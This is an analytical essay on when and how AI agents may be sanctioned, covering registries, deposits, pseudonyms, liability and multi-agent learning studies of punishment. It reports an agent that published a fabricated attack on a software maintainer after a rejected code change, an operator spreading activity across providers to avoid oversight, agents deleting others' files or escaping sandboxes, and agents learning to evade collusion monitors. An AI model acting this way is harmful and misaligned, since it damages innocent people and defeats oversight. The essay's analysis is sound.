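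WTO retaliation also isn't backdated, so the penalty in the deterrence condition is zero for a government that breaks the rules for years but complies just before the deadline. Countermeasures similarly aim to make the other state comply and repair the damage, not to punish it. Both models are therefore better at ending a continuing breach than at deterring one that ends before anyone can respond.

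The WTO's system also depends on a working panel and appeal body. After December 2019 the appeal body had too few members to hear appeals, so a losing government could stall a case by appealing.

### When permission and predictability come apart

In the 1990s the leading producers of citric acid, a food additive, agreed on prices and sales quotas. A firm that sold more than its quota had to buy the same amount of citric acid from firms that had sold less than theirs. This penalty would pass most or all of the five tests of predictability, but the firms had no right to impose it, because it helped them overcharge their customers.

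The cartel is also a problem for the argument for permission, because it could meet all five premises. Every member had accepted the quotas. The firms compared sales figures, so they could prove a breach, and they could discuss it before doing anything else. The cost was proportionate and ended once the sanctioned firm had bought the excess. The members had also authorised one another to enforce the agreement.

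The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that the norm doesn't wrong people outside the group. The members' consent can't establish this, since the customers never consented. The premise explains why a pact between developers to test their models may deserve enforcement while a pact to keep prices up does not. Outsiders therefore have a reason to inspect such pacts, because companies can describe almost any restriction on competition as a safety measure.

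The opposite case is a justified penalty that nobody planned. Suppose an agent begins deleting other customers' files on a shared server, and the operator cuts its connection although no rule provides for this. The agent's principal had no notice of the penalty and couldn't have predicted how long it would last. The penalty is still justified because everyone knows that deleting strangers' files is wrong, a complaint would take too long, and a disconnection does little lasting harm if the operator is mistaken.

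*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses a similar argument for stopping a model. It asks Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely instructs it to pause, even if Claude disagrees, because doing nothing is rarely harmful. That reasoning is strongest for short interruptions. An agent that manages a hospital's medicine orders could do serious harm by stopping, so the operator should check what else depends on it.

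An operator is justified in improvising only while the emergency lasts. Once the files are safe, the operator can notify the principal, hear its explanation and decide what happens next under a rule. The operator should also write a rule for the next such case. Blycha and colleagues mention a system from the chip company NVIDIA that can quarantine an agent that tries to leave the isolated environment it runs in. With such a system, the operator can announce the trigger beforehand instead of improvising.

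Disconnecting an agent to stop it from deleting files may not strictly be a sanction, because the operator would do the same if a hardware fault were causing the deletions and the agent had broken no norm. If the operator keeps the agent offline for another month as a penalty, it needs a full justification for imposing that cost.

### Declining, reporting and inflicting

If a buyer's agent finds that a seller's agent has lied about its stock, it can decline to buy from the seller again, or report the lie to the platform or to its own principal. It can also inflict a loss on the seller, for instance by placing large orders and cancelling them at the last moment.

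Declining to deal needs the least justification, because a seller usually has no right to a particular buyer's business. The buyer's agent doesn't have to prove to anyone that the seller lied, and if the agent is mistaken, the seller can still find other customers. But an agent that has already signed a contract can't simply walk away, and a refusal by the only platform in a market can ruin a business.

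Blycha and colleagues report that some large banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts because there is no agreed way to verify what a customer has authorised, or who is liable if something goes wrong. The block isn't a sanction, since it also applies to honest agents, but it shows that agents can lose access without breaking a norm when nobody can tell who is responsible for them.

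A refusal by one party may have almost no effect on the target. Anthropic lets some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that this is the main way the company enforces its new rule against such abuse. But the user can immediately open a new conversation, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. Ending a conversation therefore protects the model from further abuse, if a model needs such protection, but does little to deter users.

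Refusals have more effect when other parties learn of the breach. Suppose an agent gains 12 by cheating one partner and normally earns 2 per round from each partner. If only the victim stops dealing with it, the agent takes six rounds to lose what it gained, but if six partners stop, it loses that much in one round. However, the partners who weren't cheated have to rely on someone else's account of what happened, so the penalty depends largely on that report.

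Reporting leaves the penalty to someone else, who can hear both sides. It also takes little effort, which eases the problem of second-order free riding. The main objection is that a report is useless unless somebody acts on it. Suppose that half of all breaches are reported and the platform acts on one report in five. An offender then faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty, so deterring a gain of 12 would take a penalty of 120. At those rates, agents that can only report would deter few offenders.

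This is a strong argument for building a body that handles reports, but a weaker one for letting agents punish on their own. A punishing agent can be wrong about who broke the norm, and the target may then retaliate. Thousands of copies of the same model may make the same mistake at once. The loss often falls on a principal who knew nothing about the breach, and the punishing agent's principal may have to pay for the damage.

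Declining and reporting also don't protect a victim from an attacker that needs nothing from it. If an agent is flooding a server with requests, the server's owner can't stop the flood by refusing to buy from the agent. The owner can still block the traffic, and its own agent can help. Attacking the machines sending the requests in return would be much harder to justify, since they may belong to an innocent third party.

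It seems right to limit agents by default to declining and reporting, and to let them inflict losses only where a platform has given them a defined penalty to use. The platform can then require evidence, cap the loss and reverse mistakes. False reports remain a problem under this limit, since they can do almost as much damage as a direct attack. The limit also needs to define reporting as sending a message to a platform that can hear the accused. This definition excludes public denunciation, because a post that urges the whole internet to despise someone inflicts the loss itself.

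### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution uses the term "non-principal agent" for an agent that takes part in a conversation but that Claude doesn't work for, such as one negotiating for the other side. Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to these agents if they are courteous too, but Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions. Claude may treat them with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests.

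This guidance supports declining to deal with an agent. Suspicion is a good reason to check an agent's claims or stop dealing with it, but not to harm it. Anthropic also says it wouldn't want Claude to make defamatory claims about real people or take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to. That would rule out the worst penalties but leave smaller ones, such as deliberately wasting another agent's time, to Claude's judgement.

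Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but accepts that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. Punishing other agents seems to be such a case. A buyer's agent can safely decide for itself whom to trust, but if it also decides for itself whom to punish and how severely, other agents cannot tell a penalty from an attack.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has similar rules on obedience. In its 2025 editions, text that reaches a model through tools, quotations or attachments has no authority by default, so another agent can't command the model by sending it a message. OpenAI also instructs its models to stay within the scope agreed with the user and to limit side effects. A model that follows these instructions would have little room to punish another agent on its own initiative. Neither company can guarantee that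 its models will comply, and users can run openly available models that neither document governs.

### A register that counterparties can check

Existing technical standards can show that an agent is genuine and has permission to use a system, but Blycha and colleagues point out that these standards don't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted it that authority. They propose an independent public registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each act against those terms before allowing it. A counterparty could ask to see the agent's authority and check its current legal status.

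Counterparties could use such a registry to sanction an agent after an independent body verified a breach. They could decline some of the acts they would normally accept from the agent, until its principal had repaired the damage. For example, a seller's agent that lied about its stock might still answer customers' questions but be unable to take payments until its principal had refunded the buyers and corrected the listings.

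Such a sanction would give good notice, because its terms would be attached to the agent from the start. It would also be proportionate, because counterparties would restrict only what the agent had misused and would lift the restriction after the remedy. The scheme depends most on proof, because one mistaken entry in the registry could make every counterparty refuse the agent, which would do far more damage than a single buyer's unjustified refusal. The agent's principal would therefore need a quick way to challenge an entry.

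Parties would also dispute who has the authority to impose costs. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies that build AI agents shouldn't own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them, because nobody should be a judge in their own cause. That would rule out a registry run by the largest developers, but a government registry could exclude a foreign company's agents for political reasons.

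The proposal is also largely untested. Simulations are under way on a supercomputer. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on how many participants register. An agent with no registered owner would lose little by misbehaving unless most counterparties refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

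The agent then published a roughly 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh and linked to it under the rejected request. In the accompanying comment, quoted in Willison (2026), *12th February 2026*, the agent told him to "Judge the code, not the coder" and said that his prejudice was hurting the project. According to Shambaugh's first post, archived on Longterm Wiki, the agent had looked up personal information about him, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact.

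The agent later posted an apology. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and a direction to push back when necessary, but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which is some evidence of autonomy, but an operator could have sent instructions at any time during those hours.

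The argument for permission does not justify the attack, whoever was behind it. Shambaugh had no notice of the norm the agent invoked, because it was not the project's norm, and the project's own policy required treating submissions from agents differently. The evidence of prejudice was part speculation about his motives and part fabrication. The agent could have asked another maintainer to review the decision or consulted its operator. Instead, it damaged Shambaugh's reputation over the rejection of one minor code change, which the maintainers later decided wasn't worth making. The post stayed online after the apology. Nobody had authorised the agent to punish maintainers, and for days nobody was answerable for it.

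Some readers agreed with the agent that a project should judge a contribution by its quality. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side. If the policy was unfair, the agent would have a stronger claim to be enforcing a valid norm, but its attack would still fail on proof, necessity and proportion. An unfair refusal justifies appealing the decision or offering the code to another project.

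Shambaugh's conduct was much easier to justify. In closing the request, he was refusing to deal under an existing policy. He published a description of the incident under his own name, which readers could check against the public record, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub, the hosting site, not to delete the agent's account, so that the evidence would remain available. The account has since become inactive.

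Holding the agent to account was harder. During the same affair, the news site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to blame, the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as reputation working as it should. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, remained anonymous, left the agent running for six days after the attack, and faced no penalty that Shambaugh mentions. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, which meant that any company receiving a report would have had only part of the evidence.

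## What counts as a cost to an AI agent

A shopkeeper who pays a fine loses money, remembers why, and can behave differently afterward. When an AI agent is fined, the loss, the memory, and the ability to change may be split among different parties. The money belongs to the principal, the agent may not remember the fine, and the developer that could change the model may never learn of it. Whether a penalty deters therefore depends on whose later behavior it can change, and how.

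A penalty can change what an agent does within its current context, the text in front of the model during a task. For example, a seller's agent that can't take payments until it corrects a false listing can read the notice and fix the listing. A penalty can also lead whoever trains the model to train it differently, or persuade the principal to rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another model or shut the agent down. If a penalty can have no such effect, either on this agent or on others whose principals hear of it, it may contain the harm but it doesn't deter.

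*Deliberative Curation*, a protocol for shared knowledge bases, has penalties that range from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. This range is designed for agents both with and without an attentive operator. An attentive operator may respond to a warning, and a rate limit slows the damage even if nobody responds. The protocol's simulation of 100 agents triggered none of these penalties, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

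Penalties may still deter an agent that has no memory. Deterrence depends on knowing about the penalty before acting, and the agent can read the rules and its own record at the start of each session. The protocol lets agents look these up but doesn't require them to. A platform would do better to include both in every session, though the agent might not act on them. Blycha and colleagues say it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct, and suggest that the effect may differ between a coordinating agent and one created for a single task.

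### What others can take away

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, start from the penalties that governments use against cartels and look for equivalents for AI agents. They arrive at penalties on an agent's reward or score, on its capabilities, and on its participation. The table divides these further and adds deposits and liability:

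| What is at stake | Who or what could change | What can prevent the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The model, through later training | The punisher doesn't control the training |
| Tools and permissions | The agent in its current context, or the principal | Nobody explains the restriction |
| Access to a platform | The principal | The agent returns under a new name |
| Reputation | The principal, or an agent that reads its own record | The agent returns under a new name |
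| A deposit | The principal who put up the money | The gain exceeds the deposit |
| Damages or fines | The principal or developer | Nobody can find the liable party, or it can't pay |

Training reward has the most direct effect. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude. Chica's team then subtracted a penalty from a program's learning signal whenever its price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared at the highest penalties. It is doubtful whether the program bore a cost in the ordinary sense. The penalty lowered its estimate of what a high price would earn, so it chose high prices less often.

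A marketplace usually can't penalise visiting agents during training, because their developers control the training. Training also penalises only the collusion that a monitor detects. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade the monitor instead of giving up collusion, and that harsh penalties could discourage useful cooperation. A rule against above-average prices, for instance, would also penalise a firm that charges more for a better product.

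A platform can reject a language-model agent's collusive message and make the agent write another, which changes the message but not the model. The platform can also disable a communication channel, remove a tool or cut off shared memory. An agent with no channel to its partners can't coordinate with them as easily, even if its incentive to do so is unchanged.

Exclusion can be partial, temporary or permanent. Idowu and colleagues use the term "soft exclusion" for cases where the agent keeps working but deals with fewer partners and is kept away from the most valuable transactions. The agent's principal is the party most likely to respond to exclusion. A retailer whose only advertising agent is offline for a week will probably ask why, but someone running fifty agents may not notice that one has stopped earning.

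The blogger flecart compared the purposes of imprisonment in the Italian penal code with what one could do to an AI agent, and concludes that denouncing an agent works only as far as it harms the developer's brand. Flecart also argues that fines require an agent that handles money and keeps an identity over time.

### Agents that return under a new name

An agent that can start again under a new name never has to lose more than the cost of starting again. If R is that cost, including the business lost while rebuilding a reputation, the deterrence condition p × F ≥ g becomes

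p × min(F, R) ≥ g

Suppose that a breach is worth 12, the chance of a ban is 50 percent, and a ban would cost the agent's principal 60 in lost business. The expected loss is 30, which is enough to deter the breach. If the agent can return after a ban at a cost of 10, the expected loss falls to 5, which is too little to deter it, and a longer ban doesn't help.

Whether a renamed model is a new agent can also be unclear. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by changing 1 percent of its parameters and releasing "Model A.1". There is no accepted standard for deciding whether the two are the same agent.

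In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses when its members can take new names for free. Players in their model play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

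If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the norm in the previous round. This fails when players can get new names for free, because a cheater can return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The community then has to treat newcomers worse than veterans. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, which they call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, who defect against them with some probability q.

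Suppose that a tenth of the players leave after each round. Cheating gains a veteran 1 now. In the next round, nine out of ten of the newcomer's possible partners are veterans, and each defection against the newcomer costs it 2, so its expected loss is 1.8q. It also gives up the 0.1q that a veteran can expect to gain from newcomers. Since there is a 90 percent chance of still being in the game, cheating doesn't pay when

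0.9 × 1.9q ≥ 1, or q ≥ 0.585

Veterans must therefore exploit newcomers in almost six out of ten meetings, even if every newcomer is honest. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. If a quarter of the players leave after each round, the average falls to 0.86, so distrust lowers payoffs more when agents are short-lived.

If the whole community played grim trigger, it could spare honest newcomers from paying dues, but a single mistake would then end cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues.

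Newcomers can pay an entry fee instead. If the fee goes to other players, the group as a whole loses nothing. But the same fee deters wealthy players less than poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a wealthy player minds losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee must be over 100 to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 from the whole game. A fee high enough to stop a large company's agent from cheating could therefore exclude all agents run by hobbyists.

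Their preferred solution is an intermediary that certifies one name per person in each community. Players can trust anyone with a certified name, including newcomers, and distrust everyone else. The intermediary can use a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify the name without seeing it, so the person stays anonymous. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, because otherwise a principal could create a thousand agents and get a name for each.

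People might also sell their certificates. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a market in credentials proving that someone is human would mainly help sanctioned parties evade penalties, and suggests making identities non-transferable. It also describes systems that permanently record which AI created another, so that a clone can't hide its origin.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The standard gives an agent a lasting identifier to which clients can attach feedback, but it doesn't tie the identifier to a verified person or company.

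### Deposits and their limit

A platform can instead take a deposit and return it if the agent behaves. Suppose an agent fills prepaid orders and holds $1,000 of customers' money at a time. It can earn a $50 fee by filling the orders or disappear with $600, so it gains $550 more by cheating. If starting again costs nothing, the deposit needed to deter cheating is at least $550 when the platform always succeeds in seizing it, and about $688 when it succeeds four times out of five.

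If good reviews bring the agent more customers and it comes to hold $10,000 of their money, cheating gains $5,500, but the expected loss from the $688 deposit is still only $550. The deposit is then a small expense for a principal who plans to cheat, unless the platform raises it to $6,875 or limits how much of customers' money the agent may hold.

Gatta and colleagues analyse this problem in general and identify conditions under which the temptation to cheat grows with an agent's reputation. A better reputation gives an agent more future business to lose, which discourages cheating, but it also gives the agent more money to steal. A deposit proportional to the business an agent handles grows with the temptation, but it makes honest work less profitable because the principal can't use the deposited money for anything else.

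Large deposits exclude small operators much as entry fees do. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing economies of AI agents, acknowledges that the deposits in its prototype would deter misconduct only for gains of up to about 10 cents. For real use, one of its recommended settings for high-risk tasks requires a deposit of $324,000, which costs about $89 a day to tie up. Only agents whose principals have cheap capital could reasonably take part.

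Under the proposal, small operators could pool their deposits. This makes participation affordable but weakens deterrence, because an agent that owns a tenth of the pool loses only a tenth of what the platform seizes. To restore deterrence, the other members would have to monitor the agent or make it repay their losses.

Deposits also require an authority to decide when an agent has broken a norm. Friedman and Resnick consider this a disadvantage of deposits, since entry fees don't require one. An authority that keeps the deposits it seizes also has a reason to find breaches.

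### Copies of one model

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

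If the copy that gave the order has stopped running, no one can punish it. A sanctioner could punish another copy instead, but Arbel and colleagues argue that penalizing the wrong AI doesn't deter the one that did wrong.

However, copies of one model resemble one another far more than employees of one company do. If the fault lies in the model, a breach by one copy is evidence of what the others would do in the same situation. A platform may then be justified in restricting all of them until the developer repairs the fault, as regulators ground every aircraft of one type after a crash. This restriction is containment rather than a sanction, because it also affects copies that broke no norm. If the fault came from one principal's instructions, restricting the other copies would achieve little.

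Copies can also defeat graduated sanctions. Under the earlier schedule of 4 tokens for a first offence, 12 for a second and 36 for each one after that, an agent punished for ten offences pays 304. A principal who spreads the same offences over ten copies pays 40, and makes a profit of 80 if each offence gains 12. The platform can prevent this by counting offences per principal, if it knows which principal each agent belongs to.

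Sometimes nobody can say which agent is at fault. Idowu and colleagues note that when several agents settle on a high price together, it is extremely difficult to trace the outcome to particular parts of a network or its training. Agents with similar training may also look coordinated when each has reached the same price on its own.

### Who answers for the agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin identity, which ties each of an agent's acts to a human principal, and thick identity, which separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity resembles a bank's duty to know its customers. It lets the law penalise a person, who can remember the penalty and reconfigure the agent.

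One argument for penalising AI agents themselves is that penalising their principals isn't enough. A principal may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a careful one can't check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of using an agent. On this view, penalising only principals is like having a legal system that could punish a shop for an employee's crimes but never the employee.

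Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate so that outsiders could trace the action to the company and its owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the owners would have to identify themselves and that the company's assets could be confiscated. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because AIs with different goals might waste the company's resources or break the law in its name.

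The argument assumes that AIs pursue goals steadily enough for a loss of resources to change their plans, which is a strong assumption about agents that may start each task afresh. Arbel and colleagues also rely on competition to eliminate badly run A-corps, but such an A-corp could do a lot of harm before it fails. An A-corp with few assets also has little to lose, and deposits have the same limit.

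The law can also assign responsibility without treating an AI as a person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) distinguishes who has legal status from who answers for an act. A court could attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, the company that deployed it, the firm that built it into a product, or its user. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

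Srinivasan points out that such laws assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. Suppose a travel company's agent hands a booking to another company's agent, which passes the payment to a third company's, and the customer loses $9,000. No human chose this combination of agents, and the travel company may not know which ones took part. AB 316 prevents each company from blaming the AI, but it doesn't determine how much each should pay.

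Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linking it to its developer. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority the next month, but Srinivasan notes that there is still no legal duty to use such tools.

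She also lists several ways to divide the loss. Under joint and several liability, the customer could claim the whole $9,000 from any of the three companies. This protects the customer and gives each company a reason to vet its partners, but the richest may end up paying for another's mistake. Proportional fault puts more of the cost on the company best placed to prevent the loss, but a court can't work out the shares without records of the handoffs. A third option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. This seems the most practical starting point because it gives that developer a reason to keep the records a court would need.

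## How learning agents acquire norms from sanctions

A cut in training reward changes an AI agent's behaviour more directly than any other loss that others can impose on it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment, at first at random, and each gradually learns to repeat the actions that earn it reward. Because all the agents are learning at once, an action that earned reward earlier may stop doing so. Researchers use these simulations to study whether agents that start with no concept of a norm can learn to follow and enforce one from penalties alone.

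### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed groups of eight agents in a simulated world with enough berries for everyone. Each berry is worth 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent starts earning only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many others, so it can't easily learn which one caused the harm.

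Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first has no rules. The second has a taboo on pink berries. An agent that eats one appears in a different colour to the others, and whoever hits it with the beam receives 35 points, a net gain of 15. The third version adds what the researchers call a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry with the same colour change and the same points.

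Agents learned to avoid the poison only when their group had a taboo, because punishment could follow an offence much sooner than the poison took effect. Even after subtracting what agents lost through punishment, groups with a taboo eventually earned more than groups without one.

The silly rule raised earnings further for part of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and groups with both taboos earned significantly more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

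The order in which agents learn explains this effect. They first stop punishing unmarked agents, then get better at punishing marked ones, and only then start to avoid taboo berries. An agent gains at most 4 points by eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if punished, so breaking the taboo lowers its expected score once the chance of punishment passes about 11 percent. Agents have little reason to comply until others can punish that reliably. Punishing an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo it broke, but agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The silly rule produces more offenders to practise on, so agents learn to punish sooner and then learn sooner to avoid pink berries.

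Köster and colleagues tested this by placing single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents from the groups with both taboos were quicker to attack a marked agent and more reluctant to eat a pink berry. Groups that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later, but among the 15 groups with both taboos, this correlation was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

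The group loses 20 points with each successful punishment, since the offender loses 35 and the punisher gains 15. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so punishing someone for eating a harmless berry is worthwhile only if the practice it gives agents prevents about seven such losses. Early in training it may prevent many more. Once agents punish well, they learn nothing more from the silly rule, and the group loses points whenever somebody breaks it. The rule would also be wasteful if offences against the useful taboo already gave enough practice, if designers programmed the skill of punishing directly, or if food were so scarce that agents needed the forbidden berries.

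### Learning what the group punishes

The researchers decided which berries were taboo. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, instead let the agents' own punishments determine the norm. Their design, the classifier norm model, works in four steps:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a beam, the system records what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives all the records.
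2. Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image and estimates the probability that an agent in that position would fire.
3. An agent that fires receives a bonus α if its classifier gave a probability of at least 50 percent, and loses β if the probability was lower. Holding fire earns nothing either way.
4. The agent learns to maximise its ordinary reward plus these bonuses and losses. It therefore learns to punish what the group punishes, and to avoid being punished itself.

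The researchers tested the model in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Half of them earn 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, while the other half have the same preference for green. Nobody prefers blue. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one, but every agent would rather eat than plant. By the game's growth formula, a field of a single colour yields about three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. If all agents eat equal shares of each colour, the fields compare as follows:

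| Field | Relative number of berries | Average points per berry | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The other game has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind. In both games an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and agents that have only been eating turn grey.

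Groups using the model settled more firmly on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution than groups of ordinary learning agents did. They also earned more, even after counting losses from punishment. Their agents hit each other with the punishment beam about as often as ordinary agents did in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from how they used the beam rather than from punishing less.

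Which norm a group settles on depends largely on accidents early in training. If agents happen to plant blue berries and hit those that don't plant, their classifiers learn to predict this, the agents earn bonuses for repeating it, and the habit becomes a norm. Several of the 20 groups in the berry game moved towards blue, which no agent prefers. In the table above, an all-blue group does much better than one that never coordinates, but earns a third less than it could have with red or green.

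Agents that learned from the full public record of punishments earned more than those that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, though both earned more than ordinary agents. The norm was also fragile. If the classifiers kept learning throughout training, earnings rose quickly and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once all agents stop committing an offence, the classifier receives no new examples of it and may no longer identify it as something the group punishes. They therefore stopped training the classifiers after a set time, which keeps the norm stable but would make it hard for agents to adapt to a new one.

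The model also depends on visible signs of what each agent has done, and agents can fake these. In an early version of the berry game, agents in a field of one colour had little left to plant, so they turned grey and the others mistook them for free riders. They learned to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries, until the researchers changed the colouring rule.

### Punishing a partner or a stranger

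*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment by uninvolved agents. Populations of five learning agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In some versions, agents could also choose their partners by reputation, a public score that rose by 1 when an agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. The score fell by 1 when an agent defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator.

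An agent loses 10 units when it punishes another, and its target loses 3. If the target is a defector, the punisher receives 7 units in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. The first version relies on reputation to make punishing worthwhile, since agents with good scores may attract more partners.

Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both led to the most cooperation in the least time. But populations that used only direct punishment earned the highest total reward. This may be partly because every penalty lowers the two agents' combined reward. Punishing a defector lowers it by 6 units in one version and 1 in the other, and punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. The training method probably added to these losses by making agents choose at random in at least a fifth of their punishment decisions, so even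 an agent that had learned to spare cooperators would punish about one in ten by accident.

Reputation helped agents choose partners, but defection spread when they could see reputations while deciding whom to punish. They did better when they could see only what each player had done in its previous game. This is a small piece of evidence for tying penalties to specific conduct rather than to an offender's general record.

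### Penalties that grow with the harm

A fixed fine is the same for a minor offence as for a serious one. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that varies the penalty. Before learning how to play, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. The network assigns each possible action a probability σ, with higher values for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its σ is above an equal share, which is 25 percent when there are four actions.

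Suppose that the network gives four actions probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. The first two count as defections. The weight of the punishment for a defection is

w = σ(action) / highest σ

or 1 for the 50 percent action and 0.6 for the 30 percent one. If the full penalty is F and the full cost of punishing is c, the target loses w × F and the punisher pays w × c.

The agent also punishes less often when punishment doesn't work. It punishes every defection at first, then checks at regular intervals whether the other agent is defecting less. The probability of punishing becomes

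p = 1 − (intervals in which punishment failed) / (intervals so far)

If punishment failed in three intervals out of five, the agent punishes the next defection with 40 percent probability. An interval doesn't count as a failure if defections were already rare.

Tang and colleagues first tried the method in a public goods game with five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplication factor of 3. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to its owner, so a player gains 0.4 by keeping it. Four punishers can cancel this gain if each imposes a penalty of 0.1. In the simulations, agents needed larger penalties to cooperate fully. A penalty of 0.3 or more was enough at every cost of punishing tested, but a penalty of 0.2 was enough only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. When players could contribute a small part of the endowment, the penalties were roughly proportionate: 1 for contributing nothing,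 0.79 for contributing 0.1 and 0.70 for contributing 0.2.

They then compared the method with seven others in four more complex games. In the Coin Game, for example, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. The alternatives included ordinary learning agents with an added option to punish, agents that anticipate each other's learning, agents that share their rewards, and two designs that pay agents for punishing. The adaptive method did best in all four games. Removing parts of it shows which ones mattered:

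| Total reward | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained network for detecting harm | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Every defection punished (p = 1) | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from detecting harm. Adjusting the probability made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It saved money only against opponents that never changed their behaviour. These totals exclude what agents spent on punishing and what they lost by being punished. Köster and colleagues include both in the earnings they report, and Vinitsky and colleagues include the losses from being punished.

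Because the agent gives up on stubborn opponents, an opponent that knows the formula can keep defecting until the agent has almost stopped punishing it. The experiments included scripted and learning opponents, but none that knew the formula from the start.

The method also treats any harm to the punisher as defection, whether or not the harm breaks a shared norm. In the Coin Game, harming the other player and breaking the norm are the same thing. In a market, a seller's agent using the method might punish a rival for cutting prices. Like tit-for-tat, the method follows a fixed formula but responds only to harm done to the agent using it.

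### What the designers supplied

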